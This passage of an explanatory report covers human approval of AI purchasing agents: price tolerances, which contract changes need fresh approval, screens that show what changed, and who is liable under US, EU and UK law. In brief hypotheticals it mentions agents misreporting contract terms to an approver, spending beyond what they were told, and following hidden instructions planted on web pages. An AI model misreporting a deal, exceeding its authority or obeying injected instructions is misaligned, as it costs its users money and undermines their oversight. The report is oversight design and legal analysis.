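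Showing the tolerance on the approval screen would be more honest. If Lindqvist approves "US$12,000 expected, US$12,600 at most", she has agreed to the higher figure, just as the household agreed to $66 for its groceries. This also suits AP2, in which a mandate for one exact deal stops matching after any price change. She would instead sign an open mandate limited to this product from Fernhill for 12 months at no more than $12,600.

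### A cheaper seat and a larger commitment

A tolerance also has to apply to the total commitment. Suppose Fernhill revises its offer to $38 per seat per month on a 24-month contract. The agent could truthfully report that the price has fallen by 5%, and the monthly payment would drop from $1,000 to $950. But the firm would be committing to 25 × $38 × 24 = $22,800, which is $10,800 more than Lindqvist approved.

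A card limit of $1,000 a month wouldn't stop this. Dynamic linking would, partly by luck, because $950 and $1,000 are different amounts. If Fernhill kept the price at $40 and doubled the contract length, the monthly payment would stay the same and the code would still be valid.

The revised offer may still be a good one. If the team uses the software for two years, the firm pays $22,800 rather than the $24,840 that the original contract could cost with the full renewal increase. In return, the firm gives up the chance to leave after the first year. Someone other than Lindqvist has to decide whether that is worth it, because the new total exceeds her $20,000 limit. The system should therefore check the approver's authority again whenever it asks for a fresh approval.

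### Which changes are material?

A material change is one large enough that the earlier approval should no longer cover the deal. Khan and colleagues propose asking again after a material change to the seller, the product, the price, the delivery or the principal, meaning the person or firm for whom the agent acts. They developed this list for fashion shopping, where contracts seldom renew. For purchases in general, these rules would be a reasonable start:

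| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price up | Yes, unless the new total is within a maximum the approver saw | She agreed to the maximum, not to whatever the seller charges |
| Price down | No, if every other field is the same, but tell her | She already accepted the same deal at a higher price |
| Seller | Yes | A different company owes the delivery and any refund |
| Item or quantity | Yes, unless she allowed this particular substitute | A similar product may lack the feature she needs |
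| Term | Yes, whether longer or shorter | A longer term costs more, and a shorter one may end before the project does |
| Renewal | Yes, if the price, length or notice period gets worse | The cost arrives a year later, when it is easy to miss |
| Delivery | Yes, if it misses a date she needs or costs more than she allowed | Two days matter for a birthday present but rarely for printer paper |
| Payee | Yes, after checking the new account with the seller | A new account is a common sign of invoice fraud |

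A renewal on the agreed terms isn't a change, so it doesn't need a fresh approval. The contract allows Fernhill to raise the price by 7% in January 2028, but the firm would need to decide again if Fernhill asked for 9%.

The exception for lower prices applies only when nothing else has changed. A total of $9,600 could be a 20% discount on the approved 25 seats or the original price for only 20. A system that checked only the total would let the agent buy five seats too few.

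Changes to the contract's wording are harder to classify. Ordinary code can compare two notice periods, but it can't judge a rewritten paragraph about liability. A language model could find and explain the paragraph, but it shouldn't decide alone that the change is harmless, because a dishonest supplier could write the text to mislead it. A person should look at the changed clause if the contract is worth $12,000. An agent buying groceries can reasonably ignore changes to the shop's general terms as long as the basket, the price and the delivery stay the same.

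Sellers need a similar rule for promises their agents make. A shop manager might approve a 10% discount on a $500 order, which costs the shop $50. If the customer then increases the order to $5,000, the same percentage costs $500. The approval should therefore state the discount in dollars, and the agent should ask again if the customer's changes would raise the discount above that amount.

### Showing what changed

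If the system responds to a change by showing the whole approval screen again, the approver has to find the difference herself. Khan and colleagues argue that she should be able to resume the task without starting over. For Fernhill's revised offer, the finance director might see this:

| | Maria Lindqvist approved | New offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total commitment** | US$12,000 | **US$22,800** | US$10,800 more |
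| **Contract length** | 12 months | **24 months** | 12 months longer |
| **Cancel renewal by** | 2 December 2027 | **2 December 2028** | One year later |
| **Price per seat** | US$40 a month | US$38 a month | US$2 less |
| **Monthly payment** | US$1,000 | US$950 | US$50 less |
| **Unchanged** | 25 seats, product, seller, payee, start date | | |
| **Why you are seeing this** | The new total is above Maria Lindqvist's US$20,000 limit | | |
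| **Your choice** | Approve US$22,800 commitment / Ask for the original offer / Reject | | |

The largest increase comes first because the offer would look like a simple discount if the lower price per seat were at the top. The finance director hasn't seen the contract before, so he also needs a link to the full approval screen.

The left-hand column should always show the last version that somebody approved, taken from the stored approval record, not the agent's account. If Fernhill sends three revised offers and the screen compares only the second with the third, the approver may see a difference of $100 and miss an earlier change of $10,000. Measuring a tolerance from the previous price instead of the approved price is the same mistake.

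### How strict should the rule be?

Asking for approval again after every change would catch all of these problems, but it would also interrupt people over small differences in shipping costs, and approval fatigue could make them miss a change that matters. A rough calculation can help set the threshold. Suppose Lindqvist would reject one price increase in ten and get the original price back. Asking her about a $600 increase would then save $60 on average, while four minutes of her time would cost $2. At these rates, it is worth asking her about any increase above $20.

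A 5% tolerance therefore looks too generous for this contract, and a fixed allowance of about $20 would cover rounding and small fees. On a $60 grocery order, 5% is $3. Asking someone to approve a $3 increase would save 30 cents on average, which pays for 36 seconds of somebody's time. A percentage works well enough for an order that size, but larger purchases also need a cap in dollars.

A good comparison screen makes a stricter rule practical. If Lindqvist needs only 30 seconds to check one changed line, asking her costs 25 cents and is worthwhile for any increase above $2.50. This estimate leaves out the effect on her attention later in the day, which is hard to price.

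Nobody has yet tested which changes should require a fresh approval. Khan et al. predict that asking again after material changes will help people approve the right deals, provided they don't start clicking through the repeated requests out of habit. You et al. suggest an experiment that would give shopping agents revised prices and changed orders, and compare ordinary wallet prompts with ones that show the full deal.

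A firm can reduce the number of approval requests without loosening its rules. The agent can wait until the seller has added tax and shipping before it asks for the first approval, and it can present several changes together. The original approval can include a maximum price, acceptable substitutes and a range of delivery dates. When a seller changes the terms, the agent can first ask the seller for the original deal, which may still be available.

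A supplier could also wear an approver down by repeatedly revising its offer. After the second revision, the agent should stop forwarding new versions and ask for a final written offer that the supplier will hold until a stated date.

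## Who is bound, and who pays, when an approval is missing or mistaken?

Suppose that despite these checks, the firm's agent accepts Fernhill's 12-month contract without anyone's approval, and Fernhill charges the company card $1,000. The firm then has to settle with Fernhill whether it owes $12,000 under the contract, and separately with the card issuer whether it must bear the $1,000 charge. Even if the issuer refunds the $1,000, Fernhill can still invoice the firm.

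Laws that predate AI agents govern who is bound and who pays. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK specifically covers purchases by AI agents. Chargeflow sells merchants protection against chargebacks, in which a card issuer takes a payment back from the seller.

### Can an agent make a contract that nobody has read?

In the United States, an AI agent can generally bind its user to a contract that no person approved. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the transaction. The official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters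 also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left courts free to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

*From Chatbot to Checkout*, an article by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that 49 states have adopted UETA. The exception is New York, where the federal E-Sign Act applies. That act has a similar rule on electronic agents but no equivalent of UETA's right to undo an error.

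Section 10 provides that right. Suppose a shopper types 10 lamps instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the automated checkout accepts the order. She can undo the order if the checkout gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly tell the shop that she made a mistake and didn't intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used them.

The official comments suggest that the shop could show a confirmation screen that repeats the order. The screen makes the shopper more likely to catch the error, but it also removes this right, so if she misses the error she has to rely on other law, including the law of mistake.

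Section 10 gives less help to somebody who uses her own agent, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with the other side's software. A customer who types the wrong quantity into a shop's AI assistant could rely on it. But if the firm's agent orders 250 seats from Fernhill instead of 25, the mistake is the agent's, and the comments leave most such "system errors" to the law of mistake. The firm has the further difficulty that section 10 gives the right to an individual and, unlike section 14, does not expressly mention individuals who act for somebody else.

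The Future of Privacy Forum reads the right more broadly, to mean that people may be able to avoid a transaction an agent entered into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The wording of section 10 and the official comments favour the narrower reading, but a company that offers a shopping agent can't be sure a court would adopt it, so it has good reason to show a confirmation screen.

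Under the law of mistake, the firm's best argument would be that Fernhill had reason to know something was wrong. An order for 250 seats after several messages about a team of 25 might have given it that reason. If the agent ordered 25 seats of a product the team didn't need, Fernhill would have no way of knowing about the mistake.

### What authority did the agent have?

When a human employee makes a deal, courts ask what authority the employee had. Actual authority is what the employer gave, including whatever the job obviously requires. Apparent authority is what the other side reasonably believes the employee has because of something the employer did. If a purchasing clerk has a secret limit of $5,000 but the firm has paid for several of his larger orders without complaint, the supplier can probably hold the firm to the next one.

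These rules developed for people. UETA describes a program as a tool, which suggests that a firm might be bound without any inquiry into authority. But under UETA, the effect of an electronic record also depends on the circumstances and on other law. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's analysis, describes how courts will apply the law of agency to AI as an open question.

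Under Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

An optional Article 8 softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. That would help a firm whose agent ordered 250 seats from a supplier that knew the team had 25 people, much as the American law of mistake might.

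The European Law Institute, a research body, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. It has since worked on contract terms for businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents these terms as an unapproved draft, and neither they nor the 2025 rules are law.

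The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave the validity of contracts to national law, according to Chargeflow. The law firm William Fry notes that a consumer would keep her rights under the proposal even if she let an agent buy without confirmation. She could therefore still withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, whether or not she had approved them.

### When is a payment unauthorised?

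Two US federal rules cover most consumer payments: Regulation E for debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z for credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official interpretations.

Under Regulation E (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person her card or code, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. If she lends her brother a debit card for $50 of groceries and he spends $500, she is liable for the whole $500.

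CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains a similar rule for credit cards. Use is unauthorised only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The treatment of theft is very different:

| Who used the card | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who ordered online with only the details printed on the card | The cardholder owes nothing | The consumer's loss is usually limited to $50 if she reports it within two business days, but can grow if she waits |
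| A person she gave the card to, who spent too much | She owes the full amount until she tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's use | The same, once she tells the bank |
| An AI agent she gave the card to | Probably the same as for a person, but neither rule mentions AI | The same uncertainty |

The usual justification for making the cardholder pay when someone she trusted with her card overspends is that she chose that person and the bank couldn't know what she had told them. This is persuasive when the person is her brother, but less so when a company sold her an AI agent with the assurance that it would always ask first, because she has no practical way to test that assurance.

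Regulation E's wording also fits agents awkwardly. A "person" can be a human being or an organisation, so a computer program presumably isn't one, though the company that runs it could be. A single-use card adds another complication, because the wallet, not the consumer, gives the card to the agent.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Goodwin considers it largely settled that, between a user and her bank, the user is responsible for what follows if she gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns banks that they may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes.

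According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's network rules makes a cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider" but creates no new procedure for disputes. Regulation Z limits the effect of such a rule, because an agreement with the card issuer can generally lower a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use but not raise it.

Firms have less protection. Regulation E covers only personal and household accounts. Regulation Z's limits also cover business credit cards, but an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Goodwin explains that, for commercial bank transfers, state law generally holds a customer to an unauthorised transfer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. If the agent can pass that procedure, the firm will usually have to cover the payment.

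A firm can also create apparent authority by how it responds to earlier charges. In a federal appeals case published by FindLaw, an employee ran up charges on her company's American Express card, and both sides agreed that she had no actual or implied authority. The court held that the company had given her apparent authority by continuing to pay the bills in full without objecting. A firm that never checks its AI agent's card statements could face the same argument.

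### What do the EU and the UK do differently?

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way she and her bank agreed. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, although the payer may bear a small first part of the loss if her card was lost or stolen. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her card or codes.

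This could lead to a different result from the American rules. Suppose a British user lets an agent spend up to £50 and it spends £500. In the US, giving the agent access would count heavily against her, but in the UK she could argue that she consented to spending only £50. Her bank might answer that the payment was made in exactly the form she and the bank had agreed, or that giving a program her login details was grossly negligent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent takes part in starting a payment.

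### No approval

In the 49 UETA states, the Fernhill contract wouldn't be invalid just because the agent accepted it without human approval. The dispute would be about whether Fernhill could reasonably treat the agent's message as the firm's own. If Fernhill knew that every order needed a manager's signed approval and didn't ask for one, the firm would have a much better case that it wasn't bound.

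A firm can therefore protect itself by writing to its regular suppliers in advance and having them agree that an order from its agent is binding only if a signed approval is attached. This is the kind of agreed procedure that UNCITRAL's Article 7 refers to, and a firm can put it in a contract without a new law.

For payments, an agent that uses a saved card without asking is much like the brother who overspends. The case is harder when an attacker has tricked the agent. Regulation Z treats a transaction as unauthorised if somebody "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud", even without taking the card from the consumer. A user whose agent followed hidden instructions on a web page could argue that the attacker started the payment, and the issuer could reply that the user's own agent did. Neither regulation's text settles who started it.

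### Approval of a wrong proposal

Suppose Maria Lindqvist approves the contract because the agent wrongly told her the firm could cancel at any time. She gave the agent actual authority to accept this deal, and Fernhill had no reason to think she had misunderstood it, so the firm is very probably bound. If the agent's error came from Fernhill's own website, the firm could claim that Fernhill misled it, and a saved copy of the page would help.

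The $1,000 payment is also authorised, since she approved that amount. If she paid by credit card, Goodwin notes, she can still dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The card issuer has to investigate, and if she wins, the merchant usually bears the loss. But if the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered, she may just regret the purchase, and Goodwin's lawyers expect some consumers to present regret as a delivery problem.

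If the wallet had shown Lindqvist only the first $1,000 payment, the firm could argue that she never approved the $12,000 contract, and Fernhill would reply that the agent had accepted its terms.

### An expired approval

An expiry time recorded only in the firm's own system gives the firm little protection against the supplier. If the agent accepts the contract three hours after a one-hour approval has lapsed, Fernhill sees an ordinary order. Under the traditional rules for human agents, an agent whose actual authority has ended keeps his apparent authority until the other side has reason to know of the change. A court might well reason the same way about software. But if Fernhill receives a signed mandate that states the expiry time, it can hardly claim that it didn't know when the approval lapsed.

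For payments, the American exception depends on notifying the bank, and nobody seems to have established whether an expiry time counts as notice that the agent may no longer pay. Chargeflow reports that Visa's new rules require an expiry date on payment instructions and make the cardholder responsible for what the agent's provider does. The uncertainty about notice is another reason for the wallet to switch off the card when an approval lapses.

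### A deal changed after approval

The answer depends on when the change happened. Once the firm and Fernhill have a contract for $40 a seat, Fernhill can't raise the price to $41 unless the contract allows it or the firm agrees. But if Fernhill changes its offer before the agent accepts, and the agent then accepts the new terms, the firm has no approval for the deal it made.

UETA's section 10 may help in this case, and it isn't limited to individuals. If two parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects changes to an electronic record in transmission, and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a change the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the firm and Fernhill agree to compare hashes, which could count as such a procedure. If a transmission error turns 25 seats into 250 and only Fernhill skips the check, the firm could refuse the larger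 order. The rule wouldn't cover a price that Fernhill openly revised, because nothing would have gone wrong in transmission.

When a European online payment needs a code, dynamic linking makes the code invalid if the amount or payee changes. A bank that accepts the code after such a change will struggle to show that the payer consented. In the US, banks can be liable for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, according to Dickinson Bradshaw. A consumer who approved $100 and sees a debit of $110 may therefore have a claim even if the agent had authority to pay the seller.

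### Can a wallet's terms make the user responsible?

Link tells its customers that they are responsible for every purchase their agent makes, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. Under these terms, a customer who approves $120 for running shoes is still responsible for the purchase if the agent spends the money on sandals by mistake.

Link's help page then divides complaints among three companies. Link deals with charges above the approved amount, duplicate charges and unauthorised transactions. The seller deals with goods that are damaged, missing or not what the agent ordered. If the agent chose the wrong product, the customer should contact the agent's provider. That company may have disclaimed responsibility too. If so, she can try to return the sandals, but nobody has promised to pay her back.

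The Future of Privacy Forum argues that companies can't use contract terms to get around UETA's right to correct errors, for instance by making the consumer solely liable for the system's mistakes. Section 10 does bar the parties from waiving this right, but the right is against the seller, while Link's sentence mainly concerns the customer and Link. And if the agent chose the sandals by itself, the narrower reading of section 10 gives the customer no right to undo the purchase. The Forum's claim and Link's sentence can therefore both be true, and the customer could still have to keep the sandals.

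She might have a stronger claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin sees this as the main unresolved risk, because the payment statutes don't cover a dispute between a user and the platform whose agent exceeded its instructions. A court would look at what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The Future of Privacy Forum says a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user may be too one-sided for a court to enforce. Neither source cites a ruling that settles the question for shopping agents.

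### When the seller's agent makes a mistake

The best-known decision about a seller's software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it also linked to a page on the website which stated that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

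Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

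The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also rested on negligent misrepresentation (the airline had carelessly given false information that Moffatt relied on), so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot's promise can form a contract. Still, a shop whose agent offers a customer a 50% discount should not expect to escape liability by showing that its manager had approved only 10%. The shop would have a stronger defence against a customer who tricked the agent into selling a laptop for $1, because she would know that the shop never meant to make that offer.

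In August 2026, according to William Fry, a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case was about a computer hacking law, not contracts or payments, so it only indirectly supports the idea that an agent's purchase is its user's purchase.

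### What have regulators said?

Regulators have given little specific guidance so far. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It also reports that on 25 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. His remarks don't change anyone's legal rights, but they suggest that the FTC may not excuse a company that blames its software.

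A representative of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, urged Congress and regulators to consider what should happen when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make, according to the Office of Rep. Foster. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to let consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected under Regulation E, Chargeflow reports. This change would remove the main disadvantage of giving an agent access, but someone would have to decide which agents to approve, and banks would presumably want the agents' providers to share the cost.

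In July 2026, the UK Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, security checks and liability should change for payments made by agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.
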